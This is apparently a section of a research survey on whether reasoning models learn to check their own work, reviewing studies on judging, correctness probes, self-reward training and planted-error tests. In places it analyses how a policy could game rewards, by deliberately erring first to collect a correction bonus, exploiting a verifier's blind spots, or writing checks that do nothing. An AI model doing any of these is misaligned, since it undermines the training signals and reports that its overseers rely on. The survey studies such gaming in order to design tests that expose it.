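A policy's solutions can become sounder because it makes fewer mistakes or because it catches more of the ones it makes. If it catches them without help, it is doing the checking that the scaffold did. Studies of this ability measure three different things. Rollout B from the first section, where the policy forgets to double the 7 and ends with x = 7, can illustrate them.

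- Judging on request: someone shows the model the finished solution and asks whether it is right, and the model replies that step 4 is wrong.
- Decodable correctness: as the model writes x = 7, its internal activations differ from those that accompany right answers, and a small classifier can detect the difference.
- Unprompted checking: the model notices the mistake while solving the problem and changes its answer to 14.

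A model has internalised verification only if it checks its work without being prompted. A model that doesn't do this might still find an error when asked, but only by solving the problem again. A classifier might also detect a trace of the error inside the model, even though the trace has no effect on what the model writes next.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, starting from a model they had already taught to find faults in proofs. When they asked the new model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate fault-finding model easily found flaws.

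### Judging after training on answers

In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems, to test how well models judge solutions when asked. The model has to find the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

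| Judge | Main training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Following instructions | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating R1's reasoning | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 83.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on answers produces strong judges without any step labels, so PRMs may be unnecessary. The table alone doesn't establish this, because the reasoning models can write a long analysis before giving a verdict, while these PRMs only output scores. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also beats the smaller PRM, although it learned by imitating R1's text, without reinforcement learning of its own. Much of the judging ability may therefore come with long written reasoning, however the model learned to produce it.

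A training run gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with rewards based on final answers, not individual steps, and its judging scores rose along with its accuracy. On the two easier sets of problems, judging improved sharply within the first 80 steps, while accuracy rose more gradually. Some of that early improvement could be in formatting, since an untuned base model may not yet give its verdict in a usable form.

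A model can judge a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, and weaker models appear to depend heavily on this. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged 73% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem, but only 31% when it could not. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 83% and 72%. Part of each gap arises because hard problems are difficult both to solve and to judge. But QwQ's smaller gap shows that it can often find an error in a solution to a problem it fails to solve.

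Giving Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own solution as a reference raised its average judging score from 45.1 to 58.8. (The paper gives 63.9, but its four listed scores average 58.8.) The same help slightly lowered the scores of R1 and QwQ. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that these two models have internalised the skill of judging solutions. The models may also work through the problem whenever they judge a solution, so a second copy of their own work adds little.

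### Choosing among a model's own solutions

Feng and colleagues then had R1 and QwQ write up to 64 solutions to each problem in three small competition sets. They compared majority voting with selection by the 72-billion-parameter PRM. In 24 comparisons, the PRM tied with majority voting 17 times, did better twice and did worse five times. This fits what Dontsov and colleagues found earlier, that PRMs often fail to help reasoning models.

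Having each model score its own solutions instead beat majority voting in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the rest. The gain was never more than two problems, and the comparisons at different sample sizes used the same problems, so this is modest evidence that a model's own judgement helps.

The models' judgement was much less useful on problems they mostly failed. For each of these problems, Feng and colleagues list how many of 64 solutions the model approved and how many of the approved solutions were right. The table adds up their figures.

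| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions approved | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |
| Share of approved solutions that were right | 3% | 18% |

R1 has the higher share in the last row because it solved these problems more often to begin with. The researchers attribute the difference to more reliable self-assessment, but the two models approved right solutions at almost the same rate, and the same was true of wrong solutions. Both approved right solutions only somewhat more often than wrong ones, so neither could reliably identify its rare successes.

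### When judging gets worse

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a less favourable effect of outcome training. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million worked examples. They then applied reinforcement learning separately in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, and in all five together. Each model judged its own responses once from the final answer alone and once from the reasoning with the final answer removed. The table shows four of the nine models. The averages also cover coding, science and instruction following.

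| Training after the examples | AIME solved (%) | AIME, judging answers | AIME, judging reasoning | Average, judging answers | Average, judging reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 72.9 | 91.8 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 81.2 | 93.8 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 76.7 | 95.3 | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 81.2 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Across the nine models, those that solved more problems tended to be better at judging answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging reasoning (−0.53). The negative correlation depends heavily on the model trained on all five subjects. Without that model, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is about −0.35, which is weak evidence with only eight models.

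The scoring method may partly explain the positive correlation. The judge score appears to be the share of verdicts that are correct. If so, a judge that approved every AIME answer would have scored 56.0 before reinforcement learning and 77.7 after mathematics training, because more of the answers were right. The actual judge scored 16.9 points above that baseline before training and 3.5 points above it afterward.

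The steepest fall was in instruction following. The model trained on all five subjects followed 93.5% of the prompts in one test, but scored 27.5 when judging its reasoning on them. Only 6.5% of its responses were failures, so to score that low it must have rejected at least 70% of its successful ones. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that judges in this subject approve a good plan and miss the failure to carry it out, but wrongful approvals could explain only a small part of the errors.

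The test's design made such rejections more likely. The judge's instructions were to answer "insufficient" if it could not determine correctness, and the software counted unreadable verdicts as rejections. Reasoning without the final answer is also poor evidence of whether a response meets a formatting requirement, such as having exactly three bullet points.

These design choices explain most of the conflict with Feng and colleagues, whose judges saw complete solutions and whose score gave equal weight to flawed and sound ones. The two studies broadly agree where they overlap, since mathematics training slightly improved the judging of reasoning on AIME. The average score after mathematics training fell because of other subjects, especially science, where the score dropped from 73.4 to 56.2. Feng and colleagues also started from a base model, which had much more to learn about judging. The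 designs don't explain why training on all five subjects lowered the score for judging reasoning even on AIME, from 91.8 to 86.2.

The same figures show that a model can be much better at judging solutions when asked than at checking its own work as it solves a problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 44% of its AIME answers wrong, but only 8.2% of its verdicts on the reasoning were mistaken. It must therefore have rejected at least four-fifths of its own wrong solutions when asked. Some of these may have run out of space before reaching an answer, which would make them easy to reject. Tool-use training then raised the average judging score from 83.3 to 91.1, but the share of AIME problems solved rose by only 1.6 points.

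### Correctness in the activations

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether six reasoning models carry information about correctness as they work. They split each model's reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained one intermediate answer. Another language model labelled these answers right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the last layer's activations at the end of each piece.

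On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.82 on grade-school problems. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. In many cases, a weighted sum of the activations worked about as well as a more complex probe. The predictions on MATH were also well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers the probe rated 80% likely to be right were right.

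Accuracy alone makes the result look better than it is. The same probe classified 80% of the MATH answers correctly, but about 77% of the training answers were right, so labelling every answer as right would do nearly as well. On QwQ's answers to grade-school problems, the probe's accuracy was 83%, mainly because it labelled almost every answer as right.

The probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets and less well between subjects. The probe trained on MATH scored 0.63 on logic puzzles, and one trained on the puzzles scored 0.74 on MATH. Probes trained on other datasets could still rank AIME answers, but the probabilities they produced were far off. So there may be no single signal of error that works everywhere.

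The probe may also be detecting how hard the question is. It predicted whether an answer was correct with about 65% accuracy from the first tenth of the text leading up to it, compared with 79% at the end. At that early point, the model could be representing whether its approach will work, or only that the problem is difficult. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would separate these explanations, but the reported scores combine results from different questions.

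To test whether the model uses this information, Zhang, Chen and colleagues stopped its reasoning as soon as the probe estimated at least a 90% chance that an answer was right. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%, while the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. Without the early stop, the model had often kept working after its activations indicated a right answer.

The researchers conclude that the model fails to use the information it encodes. That is possible, because a trained probe can extract information from the activations that the model's own later computation doesn't use. But an outcome reward usually does little to discourage extra checking, which lowers the reward only if it changes a right answer or runs out of space. Stopping at the 90% threshold saved tokens but did not improve accuracy. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model responds when its activations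 indicate a wrong answer, which is the case that matters for correcting mistakes.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a model that does use such a signal. They trained it on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, stopped the model from verifying its answers. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. But the question states the target, so checking only requires comparing two numbers. Finding the missed factor in rollout B is harder, because the question doesn't give the correct value of step 4.

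### Rewarding a built-in verdict

If outcome rewards leave this information unused, training can reward the model for making it available. In *LaSeR* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues do this with almost no extra computation. When the model finishes a solution, they look up the probability it gives to a particular unused token as the next one. The self-reward is

r_s = β_v · (log π(z | x, y) − c)

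where z is the unused token, x is the problem, y is the solution and c is the average log-probability of z before training. The researchers add a loss equal to the squared difference between r_s and the answer checker's verdict, which is 1 or 0. A self-reward above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "right".

For their Qwen model, β_v is 0.1 and c is −23. The token's log-probability should therefore be −13 after a correct solution and −23 after a wrong one. That makes the token about 22,000 times as likely after a correct solution, but its probability is still only about two in a million, so the model almost never writes it. This low probability keeps the verdict from interfering with the solution. Training the model to say an ordinary "yes" or "no" with high probability noticeably damaged its reasoning.

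The table gives averages over mathematics benchmarks. The judging score is again the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones, but here the solutions are the model's own.

| Starting model | Judging: start | Judging: GRPO | Judging: LaSeR | Solved: GRPO (%) | Solved: LaSeR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 15.7 | 51.0 | 72.5 | 30.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 49.2 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
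| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 43.3 | 38.8 | 77.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |

Ordinary GRPO improved judging in the two models that had not yet had reinforcement learning and worsened it in the one that had. This supports the idea that the effect of outcome training on judging depends on the model's starting point.

LaSeR reported much larger gains, but it used a different method. The other models were prompted to write a verdict, while LaSeR directly trained a score to serve as the verdict, in effect building a correctness probe into the model. The score is available only after the solution is complete, so it can't correct that solution. It does help to choose among several solutions, and giving more weight to those with high scores improved on ordinary majority voting.

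A policy could game the self-reward if it became part of the reward for solving problems. In the full method of Yang, Liu and colleagues, it makes up 10% of the advantage and the answer checker supplies the rest. With groups of eight rollouts, this weight is small enough that a wrong solution can never get a positive advantage if another rollout in the group is right. When all eight are wrong, however, the self-reward is the only signal, and training favours whichever wrong solution the model rates most highly. The researchers switch the self-reward off when its values in a group are nearly equal, and keep retraining it on the checker's verdicts. Leaving the self-reward out of the advantage hardly changed the judging scores, so the gains in judging don't depend on this riskier step.

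At test time, the score needs no outside verifier. For the two 7-billion-parameter policies, it was about as accurate on mathematics as a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model. It was less reliable on general questions, where the judging score reached only 65 to 70 with training. It is also trained on final answers alone, so training doesn't teach it to flag a right answer reached by unsound steps.

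### Rewarding honest self-assessment

A proof has no final answer to match, so Shao and colleagues had to train a verifier before they could train their proof writer. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 0 if they had fatal ones. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score, and its reward was 1 minus the error in the prediction.

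A verifier that recognises a bad proof can earn this reward in full by giving the right score, even if it invents the faults it lists. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to do the same, checking whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average grade of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its score predictions less accurate. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and those grades, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly.

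The proof writer has to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the written assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. With a perfect grade for the assessment, the rewards are as follows.

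| Verifier's score | Writer's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The writer can score 0.24 by producing a hopeless proof and admitting that it fails, but it gains nothing by failing on purpose, because an equally honest assessment of a better proof always scores higher. Admitting a failure also scores higher than denying it.

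However, the formula does not reward expressing the right amount of doubt. If the writer assigns its proof a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, claiming a score of 1 gives an expected reward of 0.144 for the assessment, compared with 0.12 for claiming 0.5. "Honest" here means giving the best single guess, so a writer that puts the chance of a perfect proof only slightly above 50% should still claim a score of 1.

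A more serious risk arises because the verifier sets the standard for both parts of the reward. If it overlooks a certain kind of gap, the writer receives a reward of 1.00 for leaving the gap in the proof and failing to mention it. Shao and colleagues try to limit this risk by retraining the verifier on the writer's new proofs. They run many analyses of each proof, have the meta-verifier confirm any faults, and use the results as labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

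Repeated analysis helps only with faults that the verifier catches at least some of the time. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a fault, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million.

For this reason, the results that human experts graded are the most convincing. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. One model both wrote and checked the proofs, so it needed no outside verifier when solving problems. This took a lot of computation, as the model started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times and went through up to 16 rounds of revision. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified genuine faults in its own proof.

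In a test that used less compute, on 31 olympiad-level problems, the model revised each proof up to seven times using its own assessments, and its proofs improved with more revisions. The verifier graded this test, so blind spots it shared with the model could have inflated the result. None of these experiments includes an otherwise identical model trained without the reward for self-assessment, so they don't show how much that reward contributed. In both kinds of test, the researchers also prompted the model to assess and revise its proofs. The reward encourages the model to find and fix faults before it submits a proof, but the researchers did not measure how often it does so unprompted.

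### Rewarding improvement on a first attempt

An earlier method, SCoRe, rewards the correction itself. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a question, receives a standard request to reconsider, and answers again. The request contains no verdict and follows right and wrong answers alike, so the model can't infer from it that a change is needed. The second attempt earns its own reward plus a bonus of

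α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting an error earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and repeating the first answer earns no bonus. Without the bonus, a model can do well by giving its best answer first and then making only cosmetic changes.

A model can game a reward for self-correction by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. If training credits the first attempt with all the reward that follows, two right answers receive a total of 2, while an error followed by a correction receives 1 + α, where α is the weight on the bonus for correcting an error. The deliberate error therefore receives more reward whenever α is above 1. SCoRe counters this by first training the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, and by continuing to reward right first attempts afterwards.

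Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues found that, after training, a model's second attempts on MATH were more accurate than its first, whereas the original model had tended to make its answers worse. Training needed reference answers, but the model had no outside verifier during the test. It still had to be told to look again, so this is evidence only that it can correct its work when asked.

### The missing comparison

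No published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without step rewards and then measured how well each catches its own errors. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether a policy learns to do the checking that a PRM does during training. Feng and colleagues used no step rewards in their training run. LaSeR compares models with and without a reward for judging, and DeepSeekMath-V2 gives each proof a single score. The studies in the previous section compared the soundness of finished solutions, which can improve even if a model gets no better at catching errors.

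Whether a model learns to check its work may also depend on the kind of step reward. Suppose a policy makes the slip in rollout B, notices it and corrects its answer to 14. PURE's process reward gives no credit for such a correction, so it could train a policy to avoid slips without teaching it to repair them. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues would reward the correction directly. If the chance of success had fallen to 0.125 after the slip and the correction restored it to nearly 1, the correcting steps would receive almost 0.875 in total.

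## Tests that separate working verification from gaming

The missing comparison requires a test that a policy can't pass by writing checks that do nothing. The table lists seven candidate tests and what each should show. In the last three rows, "gaming" means writing checks because they earned reward, without using them.

| Test | Change | Gaming or dependence predicts | Internalised verification predicts | What could mislead |
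|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the scaffold | Take hints or feedback out of the input | Dependence: a bigger drop than a control's. Gaming a PRM: no change | No bigger drop than a control's | Almost any model does worse without a hint |
| Reword the solution | New wording, same mathematics | The PRM's score falls | The score holds | Rewording may add or fix mistakes |
| Use an unrelated checker | A different grader marks the same solutions | Only the training score has risen | Both scores have risen | Graders can share blind spots |
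| Move to distant problems | New story, new problem or new subject | Gains fade quickly | The model still catches errors | Distant problems may be harder |
| Plant an error | Put a false step in the model's working | The error reaches the answer | The model repairs it and leaves sound steps alone | The model may ignore its working and solve the problem afresh |
| Cut off the checks | Delete the checking text or stop before it | Accuracy stays the same | More errors survive | Most checks follow right answers, so they have nothing to fix |
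| Intervene on activations | Disable or strengthen an internal component | Checking words change but answers don't | Error-catching changes and other skills don't | The change may damage the model generally |

The first four tests can expose gaming or dependence, but a policy that rarely makes mistakes could pass them without ever catching one. Only the last three tests measure checking directly.

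### Measuring dependence on hints

Suppose a hint-trained model solves 70% of 500 problems with hints and 45% without. A control that started from the same model but trained without hints solves 62% with hints and 48% without. Removing the hints lowers the hint-trained model's score by 25 points and the control's by 14, so the hint-trained model's excess dependence on hints is 11 points.

If the four percentages came from independent samples of 500 problems, the standard error of this figure would be

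√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 500]

or about 4.3 points. The 95% interval would run from about 2 to 20 points, which is too wide to say whether the dependence is trivial or serious.

Using the same 500 problems for all four measurements narrows it. For each problem, the experimenter scores every attempt 1 or 0 and computes

d = (trained, with hint − trained, without) − (control, with hint − control, without)

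Suppose d is +1 on 140 problems, −1 on 85 and 0 on the other 275. The average is still 0.11, but the standard error is now √[(225/500 − 0.11²)/500], or 3.0 points, and the interval runs from about 5 to 17. Pairing helps because problems that are easy or impossible for both models contribute zero, so differences in difficulty no longer add noise.

Thirty AIME problems are too few for this test. An accuracy near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points. The excess dependence combines four accuracies, so its standard error would be about 18 points without pairing and 12 with it, both larger than the 11-point effect. Sampling many answers per problem reduces the noise within each problem, but not the noise from having only 30 problems. An experimenter would need about 280 problems with pairing, or 610 without, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

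Eight of the 11 points come from the hint-trained model's higher score with hints (70% against 62%), and three from its lower score without them (45% against 48%). Most of the excess is therefore extra skill at using hints. Without pairing, the three-point difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so this experiment doesn't show which model is better to deploy.

### Checking the checker, and moving further away

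An unrelated checker needs a control because a grader meant to assess the reasoning may be scoring only the answer. The rewording test, in which style accounted for 43% of one policy's gain, also needs a control.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a judge reads the reasoning in a solution or only matches the answer. The researchers took 720 solutions with right answers and made four damaged copies of each. Two kinds of damage corrupt the reasoning but keep the right answer, for example by deleting the last quarter of the working. The other two change the answer, either alone or everywhere it appears, so that the working seems to support the wrong number. A judge that reads the reasoning should reject the copies with damaged working, while one that only matches answers would pass them. The undamaged originals show how often the judge rejects sound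 work. Software makes all the edits by fixed rules, so no second language model can introduce mistakes.

Distance tests also benefit from a known example of reliance on outside help. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues put a worked solution to one programming problem in the prompt and measured success on problems increasingly distant from that one. The table compares the results with those of two training methods at similar scores on the original problems.

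| Method | Same problem | In C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Worked solution in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Training on reference solutions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

When its prompt includes a worked solution, the model does well if that solution fits the task but falls below its untrained level if it doesn't. Training on reference solutions improves performance on the original problems, but not on versions of them with a new story. Only GRPO keeps some of its gain in all of these cases.

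The more distant problems were also harder, with average difficulty ratings of 1,905 and 2,076, compared with 1,706 for the originals. But the untrained model scored about the same at every distance, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. These scores measure how well the model solves problems, so to find out whether checking carries over, an experimenter would have to plant errors in the distant problems too.

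### The first tests on written reasoning

Several of these methods come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, affects that answer. The paper mainly studied an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, which wrote an average of four sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions.

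One test was to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the assistant for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning. The assistant then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

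The table covers four of the eight tasks. Its last two columns show how often the answer changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Change after cutting | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
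| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The assistant depended on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can follow its written steps without benefiting from them.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the extra computing time doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so its exact wording probably didn't encode hidden information that helped the model.

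Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell with model size and rose with the number of terms. The researchers suggest that a model relies less on written steps when it can already predict the answer confidently.

Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's reasoning and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning had little effect. In a study of verification, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that catches the mistake also ends with its original answer. Later work has tried to tell these two cases apart.

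### Planting errors in the model's own working

Rollout A for the fraction problem reaches 14 correctly. An experimenter plants an error by replacing its fourth step with 5x = 6x − 7, then deletes the later steps and lets the policy continue. The policy might follow the error to x = 7. It might write x = 14 without comment, which suggests that it ignored the false step. Or it might write that the 7 should have been doubled, and correct the line.

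In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) sorted 21,238 such continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open Google model, into these three groups. They used only problems the model had first solved correctly, and planted the error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.

| Problems | Accuracy before (%) | Ignored the error (%) | Corrected it in words (%) | Ended with a wrong answer (%) |
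|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

On grade-school problems, the model nearly always reached the right answer but almost never mentioned the error, so counting only right answers would have made its checking look excellent.

The correction column is unreliable. A language model judged which right answers involved a correction, and its verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of right answers it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who read 500 continuations agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, but their final labels matched the judge's on only 76.0%. In most of the mismatches, the judge labelled a continuation as a correction when both people thought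 the model being tested had ignored the error.

Human annotators and the judge agreed much better (96.2%) on which continuations had followed the error to a wrong answer. But in one group of BBH cases that an automatic rule had counted as following the error, the annotators decided that the model had ignored it 40% of the time, so a wrong answer after a planted error can have another cause.

Problem difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. Changing numbers and operations led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BBH. So an easy test set will make a model look resistant to errors when it may be able to solve the problems without the corrupted step.

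Jia and Mu also found that errors spread less in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which they attributed to reinforcement learning. But that model, like the other R1 distillations, was not itself trained with reinforcement learning, so it must have learned any habit of limiting how far errors spread by imitating R1's outputs.

### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error may not resemble the mistakes a model makes on its own. Some of the errors Jia and Mu planted were confident assertions of a wrong answer, which they acknowledge no model would write spontaneously.

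In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic slip in it, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and then had four reasoning models continue it. On grade-school problems, the three models distilled from R1 corrected the slip openly in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended at the wrong number but their final answer was right. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of grade-school cases and 81.9% of MATH cases.

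The researchers call the silent recoveries a hidden ability to critique. The models recovered much less often from their own mistakes. The paper reports these recoveries in at most 1.9% of all questions, but most of those questions had no wrong reasoning to recover from. Recalculated as a share of the cases where the reasoning was wrong, the recovery rate ranges from 0 to 11%, depending on the model and test set, which is still far below the rate for planted slips.

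A likely reason is that natural errors occur in problems that are too hard for the model, while most planted errors are in problems it could solve. The larger R1 models solved over 90% of the grade-school problems unaided, so they could often have worked out the right answer from scratch when writing the final response.

Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question and by making the final answer begin with a phrase that refers back to the reasoning. They also used newly written problems that the models could not have memorised. Silent recovery persisted under every control. Hiding the question is the best of these controls, but reasoning usually restates the numbers in the problem, so the models may still have had enough information to solve it again. The experiment shows that the final answer need not follow the written conclusion, but not that the model would notice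 a mistake it had made itself.

The format of the reasoning can also create a false recovery. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters tend to follow an explicit last line such as "The answer is X", even when the steps above it support a different answer. If an experimenter corrupts step 4 of rollout A but leaves "x = 14" at the end, the model will probably answer 14 by copying that line. The paper recommends testing the model on the question alone, recording how the reasoning states its answer, and corrupting every position in turn. Deleting everything after the error, as Jia and Mu did, also removes the original last line.

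Harmless edits to correct solutions provide another control. The experimenter might rewrite 5x = 6x − 14 as 6x − 14 = 5x and count how often the policy then abandons its correct answer. If a policy repairs 60 of 100 planted errors but spoils 50 of 100 harmlessly edited solutions, it has mostly learned to change solutions whether or not they contain an error.

### Cutting off the checks

Deleting a model's checks tests them without inserting text the model didn't write. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, behave after they first reach an answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions per model and used a language model to mark each possible answer in them. They call the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection.

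More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures count every reflection, including those after a right answer, which can make useful checking look nearly useless. Even a perfect checker would mostly confirm its answers if most of them were right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. We can estimate this from another experiment in the paper, which stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer.

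| Problems | Wrong if stopped at the first answer (%) | Wrong with full reasoning (%) | Net share of errors repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 5.6 | 2.6 | 54 |
| AMC | 10.0 | 7.0 | 30 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1 | 17.9 | 19 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.0 | 29.2 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.1 | 19.8 | 14 |

By this measure, continuing to reason removes more than half of the errors on MATH and about a sixth on the harder sets. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the software may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer. Stopping early lowered scores by 3.8 points on average, while reflections added at most 3.5 points for any model in the main analysis. The model may also have repaired some errors by trying another method, without detecting a mistake.

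Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved one 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points but raised the contribution of reflections by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first answers. But better first answers leave fewer errors to fix, and reflections still contributed about as much as before, so the model was fixing a slightly larger share of the remaining errors.

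Training on examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting their mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned two models on solutions to the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of solutions that contained a corrected mistake from none to all. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. Training on solutions with more reflections of any kind raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of that gain was in first answers. Training on visible checking can therefore improve a model's accuracy without improving its ability to correct itself.

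Some studies look for the point at which the answer becomes fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds the earliest point at which the reasoning so far is enough to reproduce the final answer. In tests on gpt-oss-20b with AIME problems, corrupting 20% of the numbers before that point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the corruption came after it. In the later text, the model often questioned or rechecked its answer. Cutting this text should change little, since the boundary is defined as the point where it stops being needed, but the corruption test gives separate evidence that it affects the answer less. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar horizon, beyond which corrupting a step has less than a fifth of the peak effect.

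How an experimenter deletes text can also affect the result. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "...", because earlier work found long runs of repeated filler less reliable.

### Checks that matter only when something is wrong

A check can be useless after correct working and essential after a mistake. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, designed a measure that allows for this. They change the numbers in a step slightly and record how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The "True-Thinking Score" of a step is

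TTS = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

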